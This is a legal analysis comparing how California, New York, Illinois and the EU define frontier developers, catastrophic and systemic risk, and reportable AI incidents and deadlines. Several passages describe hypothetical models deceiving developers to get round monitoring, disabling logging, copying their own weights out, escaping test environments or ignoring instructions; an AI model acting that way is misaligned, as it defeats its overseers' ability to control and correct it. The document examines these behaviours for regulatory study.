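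The sentence on new reporting duties is oddly weak, because it provides only that the office "may consider" additional requirements. A developer facing an expensive new rule might well argue that this doesn't let the office impose one. The argument isn't strong, since the heading is "Rulemaking authority" and the sentence would otherwise have no effect.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can classify the largest developers with some confidence. A listed company publishes its revenue, and a training run several times above the compute threshold stays above it even if an estimate is off by a factor of two. For a developer near 10^26 operations, the same error could change the classification, and its own staff may be the only people who know whether it crossed the threshold.

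Revenue is the easier half of the test, but private companies don't have to publish it, and the annualised figures they give to journalists cover the wrong period. Even a company that publishes audited accounts would have to recalculate its revenue for the calendar year if its financial year ended in June.

New York's list of filers will show which companies consider themselves large frontier developers. Readers can look for obvious omissions, but a company's absence would prove little, because it might have too little revenue, too little compute or no activity in New York. The Paypers reports that the state is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. Testing a finished model can reveal its capabilities, but gives only a rough idea of how many operations were used to train it.

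The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 won't help much in deciding whether a developer is covered, because a company that thinks it isn't covered will not hire an auditor. However, an auditor could discover that a developer which accepts that it is covered has wrongly left out one of its models, because the act entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for their work.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is named after the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, and government bodies check their claims. California currently relies on companies to decide for themselves whether they are covered. The attorney general can subpoena records, but first needs a reason to suspect a company that has never contacted the state. The EU's AI Office can check more, because a notification contains the provider's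 compute estimate and method, and since August 2026 the Office can demand the underlying documents. But a provider that fails to notify remains hard to find in the EU too, because the Office has no estimate to check.

Employees are the most likely source of a tip about an undeclared frontier model. SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but the person who knows the compute total may be an infrastructure engineer who does not do that work. They also bind only frontier developers, so an employer that denies being one could deny that the protections apply. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills most of this gap. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, whether or not the employer is a frontier developer.

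## Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

All four laws require some developers to assess the risks of their models. California, New York and Illinois cover only "catastrophic risk", which they define with casualty and damage figures and a short list of things the model must do for a risk to count. The EU instead covers "systemic risk", which it defines without such figures or a closed list.

### The state definition

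As the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) sets it out, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
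- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The statutes don't define "foreseeable" or "material", and they set no probability threshold. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic is surely material and a one-in-a-trillion chance probably isn't. Because the definition concerns risk, each developer has to choose its own cutoff between them before any harm occurs.

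The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Storage matters because weights on a badly protected server are dangerous even if the developer never releases the model. The developer need only contribute materially to the harm, so misuse by a customer can count. Only New York adds that a large frontier developer may argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. That could help a developer defend a lawsuit, but the developer must still assess the risk beforehand.

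The casualty threshold is 51 people and seems to count deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet it. The property threshold is a separate test, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither. Property includes intangible property, which should cover stolen cryptocurrency and destroyed data. Lost wages and medical bills are harder to classify as property.

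The list of behaviours leaves out most accidents. Suppose a model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and releases a gas that kills 80 people. The risk of such an accident is not legally catastrophic, although the death toll exceeds 50, because nobody made a weapon, the model was following its instructions, and a human who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder or assault. The definition also excludes help with conventional explosives.

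### The exclusions

A developer can disregard a risk from information that its model outputs if people can already find substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model. For example, a model that repeats a textbook passage on nerve agents creates no catastrophic risk by doing so. A rival's chatbot that gives the same answer doesn't count as such a source, because it runs on a foundation model too. The exclusion fits poorly when a model works out why a user's experiment failed, since no public source contains that answer.

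The state definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful activity of the federal government, but not of state, local or foreign governments. They also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This second exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

Lost equity value doesn't count as property damage. If an autonomous cyberattack destroys $300 million of a bank's data and equipment, and the bank's shares then lose $4 billion in value, only the $300 million counts. Without this rule, the fall in share price alone would push many incidents at large listed companies past $1 billion. California's act states the exclusion twice, once for developers' duties and once for whistleblowers. The New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026) puts it in a separate section. The Illinois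 General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) places it among the penalties, in section 25(c), but the wording applies to the whole act.

### Illinois's wording and New York's repealed figure

The definition of catastrophic risk that the Illinois General Assembly published after the Senate vote differs from California's only in form, such as writing $1 billion in figures alone and numbering the clauses differently.

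California and Illinois differ in their whistleblower protections. California's Labor Code has a second definition of catastrophic risk for whistleblowers, which covers any foundation model according to the GovBuddy text. An employee who works on safety at a frontier developer could therefore report a catastrophic danger from a model trained with 10^25 operations. Illinois has only one definition, so its equivalent protection covers only reports about frontier models, though its general Whistleblower Act may protect other reports.

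Under the Illinois Senate's second amendment, a company that trained a frontier model was not the frontier developer of a version modified by an unaffiliated person, but the text the Senate passed leaves this rule out. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, had criticised California's law for lacking such a rule. Without one, a developer that publishes a model's weights should assess the risk that someone else will remove the safeguards, because publishing the weights could materially contribute to any resulting harm.

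The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The definition covered help with the same kinds of weapon and a wider range of crimes committed by a model without supervision, but had no separate category for evading control. The threshold of 100 people was more lenient for developers than California's 50, because fewer events would reach it, though CCIA called it more stringent.

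New York has repealed the figure of 100. It may have been in force for about a week, because Counsel Stack's *§ 1424* (2026) gives the first text an effective date of 19 March 2026, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the replacement. Keeping the higher figure would have made little practical difference, because a developer that offers its model in California has to assess risks to 51 people there anyway.

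### The EU definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies and products that use a model.

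The word "specific" narrows the definition considerably. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* call this the core of the definition. They wanted the European Commission to limit the duties to risks that arise at the frontier of capabilities, and assumed when drafting the chapter that only 5 to 15 providers would have those duties. A provider could argue, for instance, that spam is not a systemic risk because much older models can write it.

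The states don't require a risk to be specific to the most capable models, so their definition can be broader than the EU's on this point. If an old open-weight model already gives equally good help with a toxin, a provider could argue in the EU that the risk isn't specific to the most capable models. In the states, it would have to argue that its own model's contribution was not material, because the exclusion for public information doesn't cover the output of other foundation models. Signatories of the Code couldn't use the EU argument for toxins, because the Code treats weapons of this kind as a systemic risk from the outset.

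The Code names four such risks, which signatories must assess for every systemic-risk model.

| Risk named in the Code | What it includes | Nearest part of the state definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain | Expert-level help with a weapon |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Evading the control of the developer or user |
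| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | Cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | None |

A signatory must then look for other systemic risks. It starts by listing candidates under the five headings in the Act, from public health to society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, economic security, the concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-human welfare. The signatory must also draw on serious incidents and near misses, monitoring of similar models, and information published by the AI Office or its scientific panel.

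Next, the signatory analyses each candidate risk. It considers whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities or number of users, whether harm could happen faster than people could respond, whether the risk could set off others, and whether the harm could be reversed. It also considers where the risk might come from, using the Code's list of 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies (such as discriminatory bias) and 13 other factors, including access to tools and the number of users. The signatory then decides which candidates are systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm.

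The signatory has a lot of discretion in deciding whether a risk is systemic. It could list discrimination as a candidate and conclude that the risk isn't systemic. The Code's only guidance for doubtful cases is to interpret the list in good faith, in light of the Act's definition and the probability and severity of the harm.

Providers that haven't signed the Code don't have to start from its four risks, but CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour regulators might want from them too.

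### Four test cases

The table applies both definitions to four invented cases.

| Case | Catastrophic risk in the states | Systemic risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker makes a chemical weapon with a model's expert-level help and kills 40 people | Not on the death toll alone | Yes |
| Frauds using a model cost 400,000 people $5,000 each, $2 billion in total | Probably not, unless one unsupervised model ran them all | Probably |
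| A campaign uses a model to manipulate millions of voters | No | Yes |
| Hackers direct a model in a cyberattack that destroys $1.5 billion of property | Probably not | Yes |

Another 11 deaths or serious injuries would bring the chemical attack up to the state threshold. The actual toll matters less for the state definition, which concerns risk, than for incident reporting. If the model's help could foreseeably have led to an attack on a crowded stadium, the developer should have treated it as a catastrophic risk from the start. In the EU, the attack falls under the first of the Code's named risks, which has no minimum number of deaths.

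In the fraud case, the loss is twice the state figure, and theft by false pretence is on the list of crimes. But the loss must come from a single incident. If hundreds of gangs used the model separately, each fraud or gang would be its own incident, and the gangs' direction of the model would usually count as meaningful human supervision. If instead one person told an agent to make money and left it alone, and the agent defrauded all 400,000 people, an attorney general could argue that one instruction to one system produced one incident. The developer could reply that the agent deceived each victim separately, over months. The statutes don't define "incident", so a court could accept either argument.

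The EU definition fits the fraud case better, because a risk is systemic partly when its harm can spread across many people. The Code's description of harmful manipulation includes deception and personalised targeting of large populations, and its examples of other risks include economic security. A provider could still object that older models can write convincing scam emails. It would then have to consider whether newer abilities, such as holding long conversations with victims, make the fraud possible. The harm must also affect the EU market, so US victims alone would not be enough, but a provider could hardly assume that the same fraud would fail in the EU.

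The definitions differ most clearly on political manipulation. The states' definition doesn't cover a campaign that deceives voters, however many, because the deception itself doesn't kill anyone or damage property. Even if the campaign provoked a riot in which 60 people died, it wouldn't qualify, because persuading voters isn't one of the three listed behaviours. In the EU, manipulation is a named risk. The Code describes it as "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, so an ordinary campaign that used a model to draft honest leaflets should fall outside it.

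The cyberattack exceeds the $1 billion figure, but the state definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Hackers who choose the target and approve each step are supervising the model. It isn't clear whether oversight is still meaningful when a hacker chooses the target and lets the model work alone for ten hours, or approves every command without reading it.

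A plaintiff would have some support for a wider reading in California. The legislators' findings name AI-enabled hacking among the possible catastrophic risks, under both malicious uses and malfunctions, and the act requires courts to construe it liberally. But a court could not ignore the words about human oversight. The plaintiff might also argue that a model evades its developer's control when hackers bypass its safeguards. That argument is weak, because the hackers are evading the developer's control and the model is doing what they want. If a court accepted it, almost any successful jailbreak could meet the third condition. These questions do not arise in the EU, where the Code's definition of cyber offence covers attacks by people with a model's help.

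### Which differences change a developer's risk work

The casualty threshold will hardly change how developers assess risk, because they test what a model can do. A test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent can't show whether an attack would kill 40 people or 51. A framework that covers such weapons under the state laws will also cover most of what the EU requires on them.

The rule on human-directed cyberattacks also makes less difference in practice than in law, because finding a vulnerability and writing code to exploit it take much the same skill whether a human or the model is in charge. Developers can therefore use many of the same tests for both. But a developer that offers no models in the EU could remove human-directed attacks from its framework without breaking the state laws.

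Assessing loss of control takes somewhat more work under the EU rules than under the state laws. A developer could comply with the state laws by assessing only scenarios with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, while the Code also covers a gradual loss of the ability to direct or correct a model. Tests for whether a model deceives its developer or resists changes to its goals are useful for both the state and EU assessments.

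Manipulation adds the most new work, and developers have disagreed about whether it belongs in a framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. Both companies have signed the Code, which requires measurable risk tiers, based on capabilities, for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Signatories therefore need a scale for how well a model manipulates people. This is harder to build than a scale for hacking skill because a hacking test has a clear result, while a change in someone's beliefs may be small, temporary or caused by something else.

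The search for other risks requires more than testing a model before release. Capability tests can't show how much money thousands of users will steal in small amounts, so a signatory that considers fraud a systemic risk has to monitor how people use the model after release. It also has to record why it ruled out other candidate risks. State laws don't require either step for harms that accumulate over many incidents.

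These comparisons assume a developer that already tests its models thoroughly. In 2025, CSET cited a review that found fewer than half of the companies it examined reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism or cyberterrorism. The other companies could have new work to do even on the risks that all four laws cover.

A developer that writes one framework for every jurisdiction should mark which parts concern catastrophic risk. The states require a large frontier developer to follow its framework, which they define as its protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A promise about election manipulation is probably outside that definition, but if it appears unmarked in the same document, an attorney general could argue that the developer made it part of the framework.

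## Which incidents must be reported

Developers assess catastrophic and systemic risks before anything goes wrong. They have to report an incident only if it is a critical safety incident under the state laws or a serious incident under the EU AI Act.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California's definition, in the text that GovBuddy reproduces, has four entries:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
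- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The New York State Senate text has the same four entries, and Illinois's definitions follow California's closely.

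The entry on weights applies if even one person dies or is injured, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. But stealing the weights of even the most capable model is not a critical safety incident if no one has yet been hurt. The developer would have to report the theft only if it later discovered that someone had died or been injured as a result, and it might never learn of the harm.

None of the state laws defines "loss of control". It could mean that nobody can stop the model, or that the model did something its operator had not authorised. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) ignores an instruction and opens a steam valve, scalding a worker, and the operator shuts the agent down a minute later. The developer would have to report this under the second, wider reading, but under the first it could argue that the operator never lost control. California requires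 its act to be construed liberally, which favours the wider reading.

The entry on catastrophic risk is ambiguous about how much harm must occur. Suppose a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, and an attack using it kills 12 people but could have killed thousands. An attorney general could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised and did some harm. The developer could reply that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm reaches the figures in the law's definition. The developer's reading fits the text better, but a cautious developer would report the attack anyway.

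The exclusions from catastrophic risk, such as the one for lawful federal activity, apply to this entry and to the one on deception. They don't apply to weight theft or loss of control, because the term doesn't appear in those entries. If a federal agency lawfully using a frontier model lost control of it and a bystander was injured, the developer would have to report the incident unless a federal contract strictly conflicted with California's act.

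Only the entry on deception doesn't require harm. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, it therefore determines whether developers must report anything before harm occurs. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer doesn't count, and the deception must be aimed at controls or monitoring. The statutes use the words "to subvert", which suggests that an attempt is enough, so a developer that catches the model in time may still have to report the attempt.

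The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A coding model that falsely claims its program passed every test has hardly raised the chance of mass casualties, but a model that disables logging and then tries to copy its own weights to an outside server probably has. The statutes don't specify the baseline for measuring the increase. The natural choice is the developer's last assessment, but a developer that had already rated the risk as high could then argue that nothing had changed.

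The exception for tests lets developers look for this behaviour without having to report every instance they find. If a developer tests whether a model will switch off its monitor, and the model does, the developer doesn't have to report it. However, the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", so it probably doesn't apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of its chemistry knowledge.

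The state reporting form must ask whether the incident was associated with internal use. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with foundation models below the compute threshold, but New York's law does not.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

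- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition has no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, and the incident doesn't have to involve one of the systemic risks that the provider assessed, so a single death can be enough. Most of the outcomes must be "serious", but any infringement of the obligations to protect fundamental rights counts.

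The AI Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to providers of models. To address this, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers incidents in which the involvement of the provider's model led to the harm. It also specifies that harm to health can be mental or physical.

The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) doesn't list. These include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. A signatory must therefore report a serious breach even if nobody has used the weights to do harm.

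Providers that haven't signed the Code could argue that they don't have to report a theft of model weights, because a voluntary code can't extend the Act. The Code's glossary also gives the Act's definitions priority if the two conflict. The Commission could respond that stolen weights are a serious harm to property, though the provider still has its copy. A non-signatory would still be unwise to keep quiet about a theft that the AI Office expects signatories to report.

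Neither the Act nor the Code requires a separate incident report for a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. However, if a near miss gives a signatory reason to believe that it has materially underestimated a model's risks, it must update the model report, and the AI Office receives the update. This also applies to near misses with similar models from other companies. A signatory that reports a serious incident must include any related pattern of near misses it has found.

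### Six events under each regime

The table applies the definitions to six invented events. In each case the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and is on the market in all three states and the EU.

| Event | State laws | EU AI Act definition | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| A user follows the model's medical advice and dies | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
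| An agent running a cold store spoils $5 million of medicines | No | Probably | Probably |
| A recruiter's tool built on the model rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model deceives its developer during ordinary internal work | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | No, but the provider may have to update its model report |
| An agent starts to overdose a town's water with chlorine, and an operator stops it | No | No | No, but the provider may have to update its model report |

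The states don't require a report of the theft because nobody died or was injured. In the EU, a signatory has to report it as a cybersecurity breach. The Code's wording fits theft slightly awkwardly, because it refers to breaches that the model's involvement "led to", and here the model is only the thing stolen. But the glossary expressly covers thefts by outsiders, so the Code must be meant to include them.

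The death from medical advice falls outside all four state entries. The model was answering a question as designed, so nobody lost control of it, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The death would be reportable if the user had been talking to a stolen copy of the model, because the entry on weights requires only one death. Under the Act, an indirect link between the model and the death is enough to make the death reportable, and the user's decision to follow the advice doesn't break that link.

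The spoiled medicines are worth $5 million, far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk, and the state entry on loss of control doesn't count property damage. A developer would have nothing to report under state law, even if the agent had locked out its operators. In the EU, the loss is probably serious harm to property, but neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure. If criminals had used the model to break into the cold store's computers, a signatory to the Code would have to report a serious cyberattack.

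The recruiter's tool breaches EU equality law, which protects a fundamental right. The model's provider may be several steps removed from the rejected applicants, but the definition includes indirect causes. Detecting the incident is harder, since the provider doesn't see the recruiter's decisions. The Code requires signatories to check sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and the firms that build on their models to report incidents. The state definitions don't list discrimination or any other violation of rights.

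A model deceiving its developer is the only event that the state laws cover and the EU definition doesn't. The Act requires actual harm, and a model that hides its actions has not yet caused any. If the model broke into another system or copied its own weights, the Code would treat that as a cybersecurity breach. Otherwise, a signatory would only have to consider whether the deception undermined its model report.

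The near miss at the water plant wouldn't qualify under the state laws even if the agent had been out of control, because nobody was hurt. The states' faster reporting rule for an imminent risk of death doesn't cover it either, because that rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses the risk. A danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone normally counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves deception of the kind in the fourth entry.

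### California's second definition

SB 53 has two definitions of "critical safety incident", one for the reporting duty in the Business and Professions Code and another for the whistleblower protections in the Labor Code.

| | Reporting duty | Whistleblower protections |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models | All foundation models |
| Unauthorised access to weights, tampering or theft | Must result in death or bodily injury | Must result in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property |
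| Loss of control | Must cause death or bodily injury | Must cause death or bodily injury |

Suppose criminals steal the weights of one of a frontier developer's smaller models, trained with 10^25 operations, and use them to destroy $5 million of a company's data. This is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower definition but not under the reporting definition, both because the model is too small and because nobody was injured. The developer would have nothing to report even if the criminals had done the same damage with a stolen frontier model.

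The Labor Code uses the wider definition only to identify the safety staff it protects, who may therefore include an engineer guarding a smaller model's weights. But SB 53 protects the engineer only for disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules. The $5 million theft is probably neither, so the engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

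New York avoids this mismatch because its act has no whistleblower chapter. In California, the two definitions are easy to confuse. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes the whistleblower wording as if it set the reporting duty, which makes California's rule on stolen weights look broader than it is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists loss of control that results in "major property damage" as reportable, but neither definition includes it. A California State Senate press release on the bill gave "model-enabled CBRN threats" (threats from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) as an example of a reportable incident. Under the enacted text, such a threat is reportable only if it causes harm or also involves deception of the developer.

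### Causation and doubt

The state laws require a fairly close link between the event and the harm. To be reportable, access to weights must "result in" death or injury, and loss of control must be "causing" it. Courts often read such words to mean that the harm would not have happened without the event, as the US Supreme Court did with "results from" in a federal drug law in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). State courts don't have to follow that reading when interpreting their own statutes, and in civil cases California courts usually ask whether something was a substantial factor in the harm.

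Suppose a gang steals a frontier model's weights and uses it to write ransomware that locks up a hospital's computers. A patient dies while being moved to another hospital. If the gang could have written equally good ransomware with a free model, the developer could argue that the theft didn't result in the death. That argument is weaker if the test is whether the theft was a substantial factor in the death, because the stolen model contributed to the attack.

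The EU's wording, "directly or indirectly", is broader. The ransomware disrupted the hospital, which delayed the patient's treatment, so the model indirectly led to the death. A signatory of the Code would already have had to report the theft, so it could describe the death in an update and leave disputes about cause for later.

Developers often won't know at first what caused the harm, and the laws handle this uncertainty differently. In California, the duty to report begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. The developer in the ransomware case could investigate for weeks before accepting that its model was involved, then argue that it discovered the incident only at that point. New York's duty begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to establish "a reasonable belief" that one has, so a developer there can't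 delay its report by putting off its conclusion. Similarly, the Code requires signatories to report when they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm.

California and New York both allow a developer to amend its report if it learns more, which makes early reporting less risky. Both also exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which might reassure a company's lawyers but would not stop a victim from suing.

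A developer can form a reasonable belief only if it has kept evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticises the three state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The Code goes further by requiring signatories to investigate the causes of serious incidents, analyse which of the model's outputs contributed, and keep their documentation for at least five years. They must also start collecting relevant information before an incident occurs, because logs may have been overwritten by the time they hear about it.

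Automated monitoring won't find every incident either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were failures of a company's own service, and harm to someone who has never used the model would be harder to detect.

### Whether the state definitions are too narrow

The main criticism of the state definitions is that they leave out warning signs. Most of California's definition covers harm that has already happened, although the state's legislators wrote in their findings that incident reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". An analysis for a California State Assembly committee also described the reports as a way to track "severe or high-risk events".

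Gomez and colleagues argue that an event should be reportable before anyone is hurt if it meets three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. Stolen model weights can meet all three. They can meet the third because the developer knows about the theft, while the police or a hospital would see the harm and might never connect it to the model. Gomez and colleagues cite as a precedent the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

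They also criticise the American and European laws for assessing incidents one at a time. Their example is the sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Millions of images that might each do moderate harm do severe harm together. European financial regulation requires firms to add together computer failures that have the same root cause. The Code lets signatories put several similar serious incidents into one report, but it has no rule for adding up incidents that are too minor to report individually.

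Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and applied them to ten incidents to test what better criteria would catch. Under these criteria, five incidents needed an international response, two called for an alert, and three needed no response. They classed one of those three, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, as a near miss, so even criteria with a near-miss category can leave out a serious warning. The sample is small, and they chose and classified the incidents themselves. Their criticism of the laws rests more on the wording of the definitions than on this test.

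Broader definitions could produce more reports than a small agency can read. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every critical safety incident report developers submit, and New York's office has only begun to hire. If five developers each recorded 200 near misses a week and had to report them all, they would submit 52,000 reports a year. At an hour each, reviewing them would take about 26 full-time staff. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where staff have to sort through large numbers of automated alerts to find the real incidents.

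Continuous harms make the problem worse. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If those signs counted as an incident, OpenAI would have to report one every week, and the authorities would soon learn nothing new from the reports. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers instead report abnormal changes in the rate. A company might then report a rise from 0.07% to 0.1% but not the usual level. For this to work across companies, they would first have to agree on what to measure.

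The worry about too many reports is a good argument against requiring developers to report every near miss, but a poor one against requiring them to report stolen weights. Few companies have frontier models, thefts of their weights should be rare, and a developer that discovers a theft doesn't need to estimate how many people it might hurt. California and New York could add these thefts to their definitions without giving their agencies much more work. Numerical thresholds could also limit reports of property damage. European financial firms, for example, have to consider whether a computer failure affected more than 100,000 clients or cost more than €100,000. A similar cost threshold for AI incidents would cover the $5 million loss while leaving out small ones.

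Developers might still fail to report incidents under a broader definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a particular problem for the entry on deception, because the developer usually holds the evidence and decides whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review them.

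California may soon change its definition. In *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment concludes that the state will need to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents. It names how to sort that information as one of the state's main choices. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released a four-expert panel's recommendations, which include expanding incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). His announcement followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, but it did not list which further events developers would have to report. The panel also wants a shorter deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The proposals are not yet law, as Wiblin notes in *California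 has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

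## How long a developer has to report

Once an event counts as a reportable incident, a frontier developer has 15 days to report it to California and 72 hours to report it to New York or Illinois. The EU AI Act sets no specific deadline for models, but the Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the kind of harm.

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
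| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that establish a reasonable belief | DIGIT, the office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that establish a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
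| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The signatory becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |

### When the clock starts in the states

Illinois has the clearest trigger. Under the enacted text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the 72 hours start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if no one at the company has drawn that conclusion. If an engineer reads a log on Tuesday morning showing that a model secretly switched off its monitoring and tried to copy itself to an outside server, the deadline is Friday morning, even if a manager leaves the question for the following Monday's meeting.

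The act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Courts usually treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, so it is safest to assume that the reporting period began when the engineer read the log.

The 72 hours begin only when the developer believes that an event meets every part of the definition. If model weights are stolen, for example, the period begins only when the developer learns facts that connect the theft to a death or injury.

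New York has two triggers, the developer's own determination and its reasonable belief, joined by "or". The New York State Senate text doesn't specify which one governs if they fall on different days. The better reading is that the earlier one governs, because then both have a purpose. The determination trigger would cover a company that reaches its conclusion on thin evidence. A developer could argue that it may wait for its own determination, but then the reasonable-belief trigger would have almost no effect, since any company that wanted more time would wait. Illinois kept only the reasonable-belief trigger, so the question doesn't arise there.

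California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", in the text that GovBuddy reproduces. A developer can argue that it hasn't discovered an incident it is still investigating, so the real gap between California and the other two states, New York and Illinois, can be much longer than 12 days. The panel that advised Governor Newsom in November 2026 wants a shorter deadline, but that would achieve little if developers could still decide when they had discovered an incident.

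None of the three acts pauses its deadline on weekends. California's general rules for counting time exclude the first day and move a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday to the next business day, so 15 days can become 17 or 18. A New York statute also extends deadlines that fall on a weekend, but it may not apply to deadlines counted in hours.

### The 24-hour rule

All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies, in the same words. A developer must disclose a critical safety incident within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger of death or serious physical injury to even one person.

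In New York and Illinois, the emergency rule requires more certainty than the ordinary rule. A reasonable belief starts the ordinary 72-hour deadline, but the 24-hour emergency deadline starts only when the developer "discovers" the danger. A developer that strongly suspects its model is helping an attacker poison a reservoir could argue that it has three days to tell the regulator and no duty yet to tell the police. A court would probably reject that argument, since the emergency rule exists to save lives.

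The disclosure goes to "an authority" appropriate to the nature of the incident, including any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That could be the FBI for a cyberattack on a hospital, or the local fire department for a chemical leak. The agency doesn't have to be the one that administers the AI law, and one authority is enough even if the danger extends to several states. California's Office of Emergency Services and the Illinois agency both coordinate emergency responses, so a developer could argue that telling either one satisfies the rule. The argument is weaker for New York's office, which is part of a financial regulator.

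The rule ends with the words "and as required by law", which leave open whether the duty depends on some other law. There are at least three ways to read them:

- The developer must disclose only if another law already requires it to tell that authority.
- The developer must always disclose, and must follow any form or procedure that other laws set for contacting that authority.
- The developer must tell an appropriate authority and also any authority that another law names.

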